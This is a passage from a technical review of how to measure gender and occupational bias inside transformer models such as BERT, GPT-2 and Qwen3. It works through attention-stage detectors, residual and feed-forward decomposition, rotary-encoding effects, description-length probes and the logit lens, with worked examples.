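Here $W_O$ is the rows of the output projection that belong to this head. Any change of coordinates in $v$ cancels against the matching change in $W_O$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the lengths of weighted vectors like these, because an attention weight is only one of two factors that set a token's contribution. Using this measure, they found that BERT's special markers contribute little, contrary to earlier studies that had looked only at the weights.

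Kim's method can quickly check any new score. A researcher doubles one head's queries, halves its keys, confirms that the model's outputs are unchanged, and repeats the measurement. If the score changes, it reflects how the weights happen to be scaled rather than what the model does. Kim used this check on rankings of attention heads by gradient size, in 66 tests on text classifiers. Typically, only one of the three top-ranked heads remained in the top three after rescaling.

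#### Equal vector lengths

Dividing each slice by its own length before taking dot products removes the effect of length. Each dot product is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, and the difference between the two cosines can be used directly as a score. Putting the cosines back through the detector's formula would be a mistake, because $d$ could never exceed 0.25 and $b$ could never exceed 0.17.

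Another option is to standardise the values within each stage, as *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) does when it compares four points in each layer of a decoder. Standardising also removes whatever all the vectors at a stage have in common, which can be large. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that in Mistral-7B, an open decoder, the average of the vectors for different demographic groups was 95% as long as a typical single vector. Subtracting the average weakened some of the study's correlations and strengthened others, so it is safer to report results with and without the subtraction.

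Scaling vectors to equal length is appropriate for comparing stages, but it removes a factor that affects what a head attends to. The model's attention scores grow with the length of the key, as *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) points out, so a long key for "he" increases the attention "he" receives.

#### A randomly initialised model

A network with random weights has learned no stereotypes, but it still gives "he" and "she" different vectors, and those differences can produce a positive score. At the embedding stage, if the word and position vectors are initialized with the same random spread, the gender term and the position term are equally likely to be larger, so about half of the slices would have a positive product and count as biased.

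Random networks do surprisingly well on other measurements too, so a trained network's results can look impressive when they aren't compared with a random network's. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes reached 94% accuracy on the hidden states of a trained model and 84% on those of a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that both kinds of network got similar automatic ratings for how well people could interpret their features.

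A study should run the same detectors on several randomly initialized copies of BERT and report how far the trained model's scores exceed theirs. It should also check how each model orders the occupations. A random network has not been trained on text that links "nurse" with "she" or "engineer" with "he", so its scores should show no consistent relation to people's ratings of those jobs.

#### Neutral words

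Any two words have different vectors, so a gap between "he" and "she" means little until it is compared with the gap between two words that have no gender, such as "we" and "they". These also fit the template, since "We waited while they called the nurse" is still grammatical when the two are swapped. If "we" and "they" give effects as large as "he" and "she", the detector is responding to ordinary differences between words.

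The occupation word also needs a neutral substitute, as in "He waited while she called the taxi". If "taxi" is as strongly associated with "she" as "nurse" is, the association is not due to the occupation.

### Changes for a decoder

A test sentence for a decoder has to end with the occupation, and neither pronoun should come first. In many decoders, the first token attracts attention regardless of what it is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has a key unlike those of other tokens and a very short value vector. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, where many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, especially in later layers. If a test sentence begins with "He", the pronoun's position will affect its vectors more than its gender does. The swap attributes this to the position effect, but it can make $p$ so large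 that nearly every product is negative. Starting with a short neutral sentence, such as "It was late", prevents this.

The number of scores also differs between stages. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the same five readings per layer plus the embedding give 181 positions. With only 8 key heads per layer, the share of biased heads at the key stage moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so a one-step difference between keys and queries may mean nothing. Computing the real query–key weights requires pairing each query head with the key head it shares.

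Most decoders normalise before attention, so the hidden state that passes from layer to layer has no fixed length, and a detector placed on it has the full vector-length problem. Reading the normalised copy, from which the queries, keys and values are computed, reduces the problem. Qwen3 and *nGPT* (2024), a design that controls the lengths of its vectors throughout, also normalise queries and keys. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which describes software for running such models, value vectors can have their own normalisation step too. A detector that reads the vectors after one of these steps largely avoids the length problem.

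#### Before or after rotary encoding

In a model with rotary encoding, a researcher can read the queries and keys before or after the rotation. Bento writes the attention score between two tokens as a sum of two terms:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{q_i \cdot k_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{q_i \cdot (R_{ij} - I)\, k_j}_{\text{position}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors before rotation, $R_{ij}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Reading the vectors before rotation gives only the first term, while reading them afterwards gives the score the model uses.

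The difference can be large. The rotation acts on pairs of numbers, and the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. In "He waited while she called the engineer", the occupation is six tokens after "he" and three after "she". Suppose that in the fastest pair, before rotation, the query of "engineer" and the keys of both pronouns point in the same direction, with dot products of 1. After rotation, the dot products become $\cos 6 = 0.96$ for "he" and $\cos 3 = -0.99$ for "she", only because the distances differ.

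The gender swap does not fully solve this, because the rotation also rescales the gender effect. If the dot product with "he" exceeds the one with "she" by 1 before rotation, the difference averaged over both orders after rotation is $(0.96 - 0.99)/2$, or about −0.015. The gender difference has almost vanished from this pair of numbers, though it would reappear at other distances. The slowest pairs hardly turn over a short sentence, so they keep nearly all of the difference. A study that reads after rotation should therefore use templates with several different distances between the occupation and the pronouns.

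It makes sense to measure both before rotation, to see what the words contribute, and after it, to see what the head does with them. The difference between the two measurements is the effect of position, which will be small for some heads. Bento's paper introduces a number, computed from a head's weights alone, for how much rotation can change the head's scores. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, this number was low for heads that continue a repeated sequence by matching content.

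Models also vary in how many pairs of dimensions they rotate. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* reports that Gemma 4 rotates only 25% of the pairs in its full-attention layers but all of them in the layers with a limited attention window. A score measured after rotation can therefore differ between two neighbouring layers because they rotate different shares of the pairs. Values are not rotated, so a detector placed there involves no choice between measuring before and after rotation. *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) plotted vector lengths in Gemma 7B and found patterns due to rotation in the queries and keys but none in the values.

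Even with rotation, comparing queries with queries is unsafe. Kim shows that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down can still leave the output unchanged, and Bento shows that each rotating pair can have its own scale.

### Later studies

No one appears to have published a replication of the 61-position experiment. Nemani and colleagues repeat its conclusions in their survey without testing them. Later studies have located bias by layer, head or component type, and their results only partly support a pattern that repeats in every layer.

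Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, trained BERT to recognise 28 occupations from short biographies, once with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and once with the original imbalance. The model trained on the imbalanced data made much less fair predictions, with an average gap between the genders of 0.42, compared with 0.13 for the other model. Yet the two models' attention weights and hidden states differed only slightly more than those from repeated runs on the same data, and by about the same amount in every layer. They conclude that no specific layer produces the bias. However, their experiment concerns bias from additional training, whereas Li and colleagues studied the original BERT.

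*Bias A-head?* (2023) scored all 144 heads of BERT-base by their effect on a standard test of associations between sentences. Most heads scored close to zero, but a few, spread over all layers, scored much higher. Li and colleagues count any head with a positive product as biased, however small, so their shares of biased heads can be high even if only a few heads matter. In GPT-2, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) selected the 200 attention features that differed most between stereotyped and other text. The first layer had 30 of them and the sixth had 23, compared with about 17 per layer if they were spread evenly.

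The location may also depend on the kind of bias. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a two-layer transformer on people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. A bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and a preference for humans over animals mainly in the second. A profile for gender and occupations may therefore be of little use for locating other stereotypes, even in the same model.

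The later study closest to the 2021 experiment is Robbani's, which took measurements at 1,089 points in Mistral-7B. Of these, 1,024 are the outputs of single attention heads before the output projection (the averaged-attention stage), and the rest are hidden states and feed-forward outputs. Robbani measured how far apart the vectors for 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, were at each point, using cosines, which ignore vector length. Robbani then correlated these distances with how differently the same groups had answered real surveys.

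The best heads matched the surveys better than the best hidden states for all six combinations of attributes. For groups defined by religion and party, the correlation was 0.60 for the best head and 0.26 for the best hidden state. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates the correlation. Even with shuffled group labels, the best head could still reach between 0.34 and 0.46. After correcting for this, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.17, and the heads still matched the surveys better in five of the six combinations. Random 128-number projections of the hidden state did no better than the hidden state itself, so the heads' advantage did not come from having fewer numbers. Heads also matched the surveys better than hidden states in Qwen3-8B.

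Information about social groups was thus clearest at the stage where Li and colleagues found negative scores. This makes it less likely that averaging removes such information, though Robbani measured differences in opinion rather than stereotypes about jobs. The model also may not use the information, because replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed Mistral's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Robbani did not examine queries, keys or values, so the main result of 2021, the high scores of the queries and keys, still comes from one experiment with one model.

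## Why the residual connection and feed-forward network are measured apart from attention

In every layer of BERT, the detectors scored the layer output higher than the averaged attention. Li and colleagues conclude that the part of the layer between these two points increases bias. This part, which they call the residual attention part, contains six operations: the output projection, a residual addition, a normalisation, the feed-forward network, a second addition and a second normalisation. Measuring only before and after all six cannot show which of them raised the score, or whether any of them added bias.

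Unlike attention, all six operations work on one token at a time. A high score at the layer output could come from a feed-forward network that strengthens the link between "nurse" and "she", or from the residual connection, which restores whatever link the layer's input already had. If it comes from the residual connection, the cause lies in an earlier layer or in the embedding, and editing this layer's feed-forward network would not address the cause.

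### How an association gets past attention

A small example with vectors of two numbers and no normalisation shows the problem. The first number is positive for female and negative for male, and the second stands for everything else. Suppose that every head in the layer attends to the marker at the end of the sentence, so that attention gives "nurse", "she" and "he" the same vector, whose first number is zero. Suppose also that the feed-forward network slightly increases the first number for "nurse" and doesn't change the pronouns. The last column gives the dot product of "nurse" and "she" minus that of "nurse" and "he".

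| Reading | "nurse" | "she" | "he" | Lean of "nurse" towards "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | 8 |
| Attention output | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After the first addition | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 8 |
| Feed-forward output | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| After the second addition | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 12 |

Of the lean of 12 at the end of the layer, 8 was already in the layer's input and bypassed attention unchanged, and the feed-forward network added the other 4. With readings only at the attention output and the end of the layer, the lean rises from 0 to 12, so the residual attention part seems to have created all of it. A detector on the feed-forward output alone would miss even the 4 that the network added, because it compares the network's output for "nurse" with its output for the pronouns, which is zero here.

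A simple improvement, which needs no new detectors, is to compare a layer's output with its input (the previous layer's output) instead of with its averaged attention. In the example, the lean rises from 8 to 12, which is the layer's real effect. Li and colleagues had both readings for every layer. They report that the score falls at averaged attention and recovers at the layer output, as one would expect if each layer mostly returned to the bias it started with.

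### How much a layer takes from other tokens

Whether real layers resemble the example depends on the size of attention's output relative to the vector that bypasses it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* by splitting the output of the attention block (attention, the first residual addition and the first normalisation) into one part for each token in the sentence.

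Attention's output is already a sum over tokens, and the residual connection only adds one more vector. Normalisation looks harder to split because it divides by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. But the layer computes that number once, from the complete vector, and then divides everything by it. Every part can therefore use the same divisor. For any part $a$ of token $i$'s vector, the normalised part is

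$$G_i(a) = \gamma \odot \frac{a - m(a)}{s(x_i + o_i)}$$

and the output of the attention block is exactly

$$z_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} G_i\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} v^h_j W^h_O\Big)}_{\text{from other tokens}} + \underbrace{G_i\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ii} v^h_i W^h_O\Big) + G_i(x_i)}_{\text{from the token itself}} + \text{constant}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and the constant comes from the learned terms $b_O$ and $\beta$. The share from other tokens is the length of the first part divided by the summed lengths of the first and second parts. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated it for 992 Wikipedia passages, adding one component at a time.

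| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Also the size of the transformed value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the whole block is included, the part of a token's new vector that comes from the token itself is about four times as long as the part from all other tokens together. Attention weights alone suggest that the vector comes almost entirely from other tokens. An earlier method assumed that attention and the residual connection count equally, which puts the share from other tokens at 48.6% for BERT-base, far above the measured share.

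Kobayashi and colleagues trace attention's small share to several causes. The value and output projections of BERT-base shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length. Heads also tend to give their largest weights to tokens with short value vectors, so much of the attention has little effect. The learned scale $\gamma$ in the normalisation further reduces attention's contribution relative to that of the residual connection.

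These shares compare vector lengths, and a short vector can still affect the model's prediction. If the 18.8% contains the only difference between a sentence about a male nurse and one about a female nurse, it determines which pronoun the model predicts. The shares also apply to one layer at a time. From the second layer on, a token's "own" vector already contains information from other tokens. If the shares were exact weights, $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of a token's vector would remain unmixed after 12 layers.

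The average also hides differences that affect bias tests:

- Early layers of BERT-base take more from other tokens than late ones.
- In the middle and late layers, the share is 19–30% for masked words, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. A test that asks BERT to fill in "his" or "her" therefore reads from a position that depends more on context than the occupation word does.
- Rarer words take less from their neighbours in BERT-base, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between rarity and share. "Actuary" may keep more of its own embedding than "doctor", so a difference between the two occupations at the layer output need not be a difference in stereotype. In smaller versions of BERT the correlation disappears or reverses.
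- The share falls from 37% in BERT-tiny, which has few layers, to 15% in BERT-large.

Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure social bias, although they suggest their method could help explain it. Their results make the residual connection the most likely reason for the recovery at BERT's layer output. To confirm this, someone would have to split the detectors' scores in the same way.

### How the feed-forward network changes the balance

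The feed-forward network receives a vector for "nurse" that already mixes parts from "he", "she" and the rest of the sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues extended their decomposition to the whole layer in 2023 to measure how the network changes this mixture.

GELU, the nonlinear function in the middle of the feed-forward network, prevents each word's contribution from being calculated separately. Suppose one of the 3,072 hidden units receives 2 from "she" and −1 from "he", for a total of 1. GELU turns 1 into 0.84. Applied to the two parts separately, it gives 1.95 and −0.16, which can't serve as the words' contributions because they add up to about 1.8 instead of 0.84.

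Kobayashi and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. It scales all the inputs up together from zero to their actual values and tracks how sensitive the output is along the way. Each input's contribution is its size times the average sensitivity. The contributions always add up to the change in the output, and since GELU of zero is zero, they add up to the output itself. For a hidden unit that receives $a_j$ from token $j$ and $S$ in total, the integral has a simple solution:

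$$\mathrm{IG}_j = a_j \int_0^1 \mathrm{GELU}'(tS)\, dt = a_j\, \frac{\mathrm{GELU}(S)}{S} = a_j\, \Phi(S)$$

Here $\Phi(S)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $S$. In the example, $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84, so "she" contributes 1.68 and "he" −0.84, which add up to 0.84.

The formula also shows how a network that never mixes tokens can change their relative influence. Within one hidden unit, GELU multiplies every token's part by the same factor, but the factor differs between units. Suppose that unit A receives only 2 from "she", while unit B receives 3 from "he" and −4 from "nurse" itself, for a total of −1. Before GELU, "he" has the larger part, 3 against 2. The factor is 0.98 for unit A and 0.16 for unit B, so after GELU "she" has the larger part, 1.95 against 0.48.

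Kobayashi and colleagues tabulated every token's contribution to every other token before and after each component. They calculated the rank correlation between the two tables and subtracted it from 1, so a component that leaves the order of contributions unchanged scores 0. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation scored 0.27 and 0.38, so a study that treats it as mere rescaling would overlook a larger change than the feed-forward network makes. The feed-forward effect was strongest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT, and in the early layers of GPT-2.

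They also listed the word pairs whose connection the feed-forward network strengthened most. Many of these pairs form a linguistic unit, such as pieces of one word or parts of a compound like "soap opera". In layer 9 of BERT, the ten most strengthened pairs include "teacher" and "she", which means that the network increased the contribution of "teacher" to the vector for "she". A feed-forward network can therefore act on the kind of link that a bias test looks for, although this pair doesn't prove a stereotype. The passages may simply have mentioned a particular woman who taught, and the study did not swap genders or compare the pair with "teacher" and "he". How often two words occur together in Wikipedia hardly predicted which pairs the network strengthened, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.14, so a researcher can't use those counts to guess which occupations it will affect.

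### Where neighbouring components cancel

The feed-forward network changes the mixture substantially, but the residual connection and normalisation undo much of that change before the next layer can use it. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector that bypasses the network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two pulls the mixture back towards its earlier state. The normalisation that follows (in GPT-2, the one at the start of the next layer) pulls it back further.

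Kobayashi and colleagues traced the effect to a few dimensions in which the feed-forward output has extreme values and the learned scale $\gamma$ is small. When they ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest scale, about 8 of 768 in BERT-base, the network's score fell from 0.21 to 0.09. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

Measuring bias directly on the feed-forward output can therefore mislead, because a dot product over all 768 numbers could depend mainly on eight that the next operation shrinks. Multiplying the output by $\gamma$ first, or measuring again after normalisation, shows how much of the association remains.

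One formula in the paper's appendix also needs correcting before anyone repeats the calculation. The vector that bypasses the feed-forward network contains a part from every token, but the formula adds back only the part from token $i$ itself, so the parts do not sum to the layer's output. The correct version adds each token's bypassed part to its feed-forward part. If the original code follows the printed equations, the correction would change the 0.27 for BERT's normalisation but not the 0.21 for the feed-forward network, which comes from an earlier step.

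### Results from newer and larger models

Most current decoders never normalise the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. This makes the split easier, because a layer's output is simply

$$y_i = x_i + o_i + f_i$$

with no shared divisor to account for.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, derived the 2021 decomposition for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. To test whether the results are similar across models, they trained an image classifier to recognise texts from the contribution maps of Llama and Gemma models, then tested it on maps of the same texts from Qwen2-1.5B. It was correct in 18.5% of cases, compared with 52.6% when the maps showed plain attention weights averaged over all layers. The contributions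 seem to differ more between model families than the attention weights do, so a researcher should measure them again in each new model.

The full-layer version has not scaled as well. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integral numerically and warn that this would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. Using $\Phi(S)$ avoids the integration for GELU, but a sentence of $n$ tokens still requires computing $n^2$ contributions in every hidden unit. Llama and Qwen models also use a gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two projections of its input, so the tokens in a unit no longer share one common factor.

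Studies of larger models have mostly measured just the size of each component's whole output and whether it points with or against the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) made these measurements for attention and the feed-forward network in Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, both outputs became much smaller around the middle of the network, especially attention's, and grew again only in the last few layers. Their direction changed around the middle too. After the first few layers, the outputs in the first half mostly pointed against the stream, which suggests that they erased information. In the second half they pointed with it and strengthened what was there. The results come from ten mathematics problems and describe whole vectors, in which gender is a small part. Still, they suggest that a high bias score late in a large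 model may be mostly carried over from earlier layers.

Attention and the feed-forward network can also have opposite effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) recorded the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward network in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where the vectors were most compressed, attention raised their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they spread over, by 5.4% on average, and the feed-forward network lowered it by 6.6%. The effects had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset. A single measurement at the end of the layer would combine them and show almost no change.

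Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a similar opposition between attention and the feed-forward network when looking for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The study covered 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. In block 9 of Llama-3.2-3B, attention's output pushed true and false statements apart along the truth direction by 1.63 standard deviations, and the feed-forward output pushed them the other way by 1.43.

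The sign of the second result depended on where Vicidomini had fitted the direction. In block 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the feed-forward network appeared to support the distinction when the direction was fitted at the block's output, where the network's output scored +0.57. With a direction fitted just before the network, the network's output scored −0.41. The block's output already contains what the network has added, so a direction fitted there partly measures the network against itself. A gender direction fitted this way could make a feed-forward network that weakens a stereotype look like the stereotype's source.

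None of these studies measured social bias. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender and race bias through attention and the feed-forward network separately in GPT-2 medium, but it intervened in the model instead of splitting its vectors.

### Splitting the residual attention part into readings

The table lists the vectors to record in each layer. In BERT, adding $o_i$, $z_i$ and $f_i$ to the original five readings per layer raises the number of positions from 61 to 97.

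| Reading | BERT: normalisation after each addition | Most current decoders: normalisation before each block |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input | $x_i$ | $x_i$, which attention receives as $\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$ |
| Attention output, all heads combined | $o_i$ | $o_i$ |
| After the first addition | $z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + o_i)$ | $z_i = x_i + o_i$ |
| Feed-forward output | $f_i$ | $f_i$ |
| Layer output | $y_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + f_i)$ | $y_i = z_i + f_i$ |

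Standard software returns only hidden states, so it is easy to skip $z_i$, the reading between attention and the feed-forward network. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, recorded both $z_i$ and the layer outputs, a total of 26 points in BERT-base. They trained a probe at each point to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. In BERT-base, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, the best point was a $z_i$ in the middle layers, which a study of hidden states would have missed.

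To compare the readings, a researcher needs a single gender direction $w$ for the layer. The difference between the average vectors of "she" and "he" at the layer's input is a good choice, because it contains nothing that the layer itself has added. The lean of "nurse" at any reading is then its dot product with $w$. In a decoder, the parts add up exactly:

$$w \cdot y_i = \underbrace{w \cdot x_i}_{\text{carried past attention}} + \underbrace{w \cdot o_i}_{\text{added by attention}} + \underbrace{w \cdot f_i}_{\text{added by feed-forward}}$$

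In the example with vectors of two numbers, $w$ is (4, 0) and the three terms are 8, 0 and 4. This also recovers the feed-forward contribution that the detector missed.

For BERT, each part has to pass through the normalisations that follow it. If $G_i$ stands for the first normalisation and $G'_i$ for the second, each with its divisor fixed at the value the model actually used, the split becomes

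$$w \cdot y_i = w \cdot G'_i(G_i(x_i)) + w \cdot G'_i(G_i(o_i)) + w \cdot G'_i(f_i) + \text{terms from } \beta$$

Each term needs the same gender swap, comparison across occupations and controls as the detector scores.

#### Checks and special cases

Before interpreting any of the recorded parts, the researcher should confirm that they add up to the layer's output. Vicidomini made this check in every run and found a typical relative error of about one part in ten million. The check requires 32-bit precision because the parts are small differences between large vectors.

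The check catches mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output again before adding it to the residual stream. When Vicidomini read the outputs before this extra step, which is correct for Llama and Qwen, the relative error was 0.94. Reading them after the step reduced the error to almost zero.

Some models, such as Pythia and Phi-2, run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel on the same input. The three-part sum still holds, but the model never computes $x_i + o_i$, so there is no intermediate state to measure between the two components. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Swapping "he" and "she" may send "nurse" to different experts, in which case the two versions of the sentence don't test the same network. In the two mixture-of-experts models that Vicidomini examined,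 attention behaved as it did in other models, but the feed-forward results were irregular. A bias study should record which experts each version used.

In decoders, measurements can also use either the raw residual stream or its normalised copy. The choice hardly mattered for Vigneaux and colleagues' probes on GPT-2, which recovered 77.6% of grammatical links from the raw vectors and 77.4% from the normalised ones. But a trained probe can compensate for most of what normalisation does and a fixed dot product can't, so it is safer to report bias scores for both the raw and normalised vectors.

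#### Following an inherited lean backwards

When the carried term is the largest, a researcher can split the previous layer's output in the same way, since that output is the current layer's input, and continue down to the embedding. In a decoder without extra normalisations, a token's final hidden state is the sum of its embedding and every attention and feed-forward output. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so this sum has 73 terms.

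The full sum needs one gender direction for all layers, but gender may not keep the same direction throughout the network. A large term shows only where the model wrote the association into the vector for "nurse". If an attention head in layer 20 copied the association from another word's vector, a feed-forward network in layer 5 may have written it into that vector first.

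## Layer-by-layer profiles from probes and early decoding

Many studies skip the stages within a layer and score only the hidden state at the end of each layer. Plotting these scores against depth gives a layerwise profile. Two common methods produce such a profile without using attention weights. One is to train a probe on each layer's vectors to recover gender or another label. The other, called early decoding or the logit lens, is to apply the model's output layer to an earlier layer's vectors and see which words it would predict.

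### Measuring how easily a probe reads gender

Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing layers, because a large enough probe can learn almost any set of labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) showed this with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. One probe was trained to predict each word's part of speech, and another to predict a tag chosen at random for each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's embeddings, the probe for random tags was more accurate (96.3% against 93.7%), although it could only memorise which tag each word had been given.

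Minimum description length probing also counts how much data the probe needs. Suppose a sender knows the gender of the person described in each of $n$ texts, and a receiver has only the model's vectors for those texts. The sender transmits the genders in blocks. In the first block each label costs one bit, because the receiver has nothing to learn from yet. Sender and receiver then train identical classifiers on that block and use the predictions to shorten the code for the next one. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the classifier gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction is almost free and a confident mistake is expensive. The total length is

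$$L = \underbrace{m \log_2 K}_{\text{first block}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}}_{\text{later blocks}}$$

where $m$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels (two here), and $q_i$ is the probability that the classifier trained on the earlier blocks gave to the correct label of text $i$. Without a classifier, the code would take $n \log_2 K$ bits. Dividing that number by $L$ gives the compression, which is higher when gender is easier to read.

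The table shows the code length needed to send 16 labels from two layers. For simplicity, the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
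| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | 16 | | 5.35 | | 7.54 |

The compression is 3.0 for layer A and 2.1 for layer B. Both classifiers are equally accurate by the last block, so final accuracy would not distinguish the layers, but the classifier for layer A needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy.

In the ELMo experiment, encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits and encoding the parts of speech took 173. Code length therefore ranked the parts of speech as easier to predict, while accuracy had ranked the random tags as easier. Code length gave the correct order in all ten probe settings Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy gave the wrong one in eight. Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy was 94.0% on a trained layer and 90.3% on a random one, but the random layer's code was 43% longer.

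### Gender in the layers of BERT and other encoders

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied this method to Bias in Bios, a set of 396,347 biographies labelled with each person's gender and occupation. They measured the compression of gender at every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and JINA Embeddings, an encoder used for document search. As a baseline, they repeated each measurement on a copy of the model with random weights.

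They describe one pattern for all the models. The gender signal falls through much of the network, usually until close to the final layers, where gender is easier to read from the random network than from the trained one. It then rises and is strongest in the last layer. The models differ more in the early layers. Compression was already high in the first layer of BERT-large but low in the early layers of BERT-base, so it had less room to fall in BERT-base.

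In the last layer, compression reached 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. At 23.47, encoding a gender label takes about 0.04 bits on average, as if the classifier had given the correct gender a probability of 97%. (The paper's printed formula inverts the ratio and would give values below 1.) RoBERTa-base had lower values, up to about 10 in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's plot.

They suggest that the early layers represent general features of language instead of gender and that later layers reintroduce gender. But each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's vectors, so gender information that had disappeared from all of them could not come back. The network must have kept the information, and the dip must mean that it became harder to read from the vectors the probe received.

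A decoder can have a very different profile. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to recover the gender suggested by the name at the end of a message. Probe accuracy was at chance for the embeddings, peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 of 28, and stayed between 61% and 68% in most later layers. The two studies also used different texts and measures, so the type of model may not explain the difference.

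### Readable gender is not a stereotype

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a layer biased if gender compresses better there than in the random network by more than a chosen threshold. This shows only that gender can be read from the layer. The profile could look the same in a model that associated every occupation equally with men and women. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar argue that a model could use this information where it shouldn't, for example when matching CVs to jobs. That risk is a good reason to test such a system, but the profile alone doesn't show that the system discriminates.

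A probe can test for stereotypes if the researcher changes the texts or the labels. The researcher can, for example, train it on sentences that state a person's gender and apply it to sentences that don't, such as "The nurse had forgotten the keys". If the probe's predictions follow people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, the layer contains a stereotype.

*Fairness Mediator* (2025) instead trained probes directly on stereotyped associations, using feed-forward activations from a 32-layer model. Scores tended to rise with depth. Attributes with fewer social groups generally scored higher, perhaps because there were fewer answers to choose from, so the heights of the profiles are not directly comparable across attributes.

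A low score can also mislead. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied how probe scores depend on the share of texts that mention the attribute at all. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that 30% of texts contain a gender marker and the probe separates these perfectly, with unmarked texts halfway between the two groups. In 9% of pairs both texts have a marker, and in 42% only one does. The probe ranks all of these correctly and guesses on the other 49%, so its AUC is

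$$0.09 + 0.42 + \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755$$

No probe could do better on these texts, however clearly the model represents gender. In tests on open models, Hai and Li's probes scored close to 1.0 when every sentence had a marker, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on more realistic text. Hai and Li also show that halving the share of texts with a marker means about four times as many texts are needed to detect it. A score near chance may therefore mean that the sample was too small.

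### Decoding a layer early

The logit lens needs no training. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for GPT-2. Decoders normalise the final hidden state and multiply it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The lens does the same with the hidden state $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\right)$$

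To measure an occupational stereotype, a researcher might enter "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word, layer by layer. The logarithm of their ratio is a dot product:

$$\log \frac{p_\ell(\text{she})}{p_\ell(\text{he})} = (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

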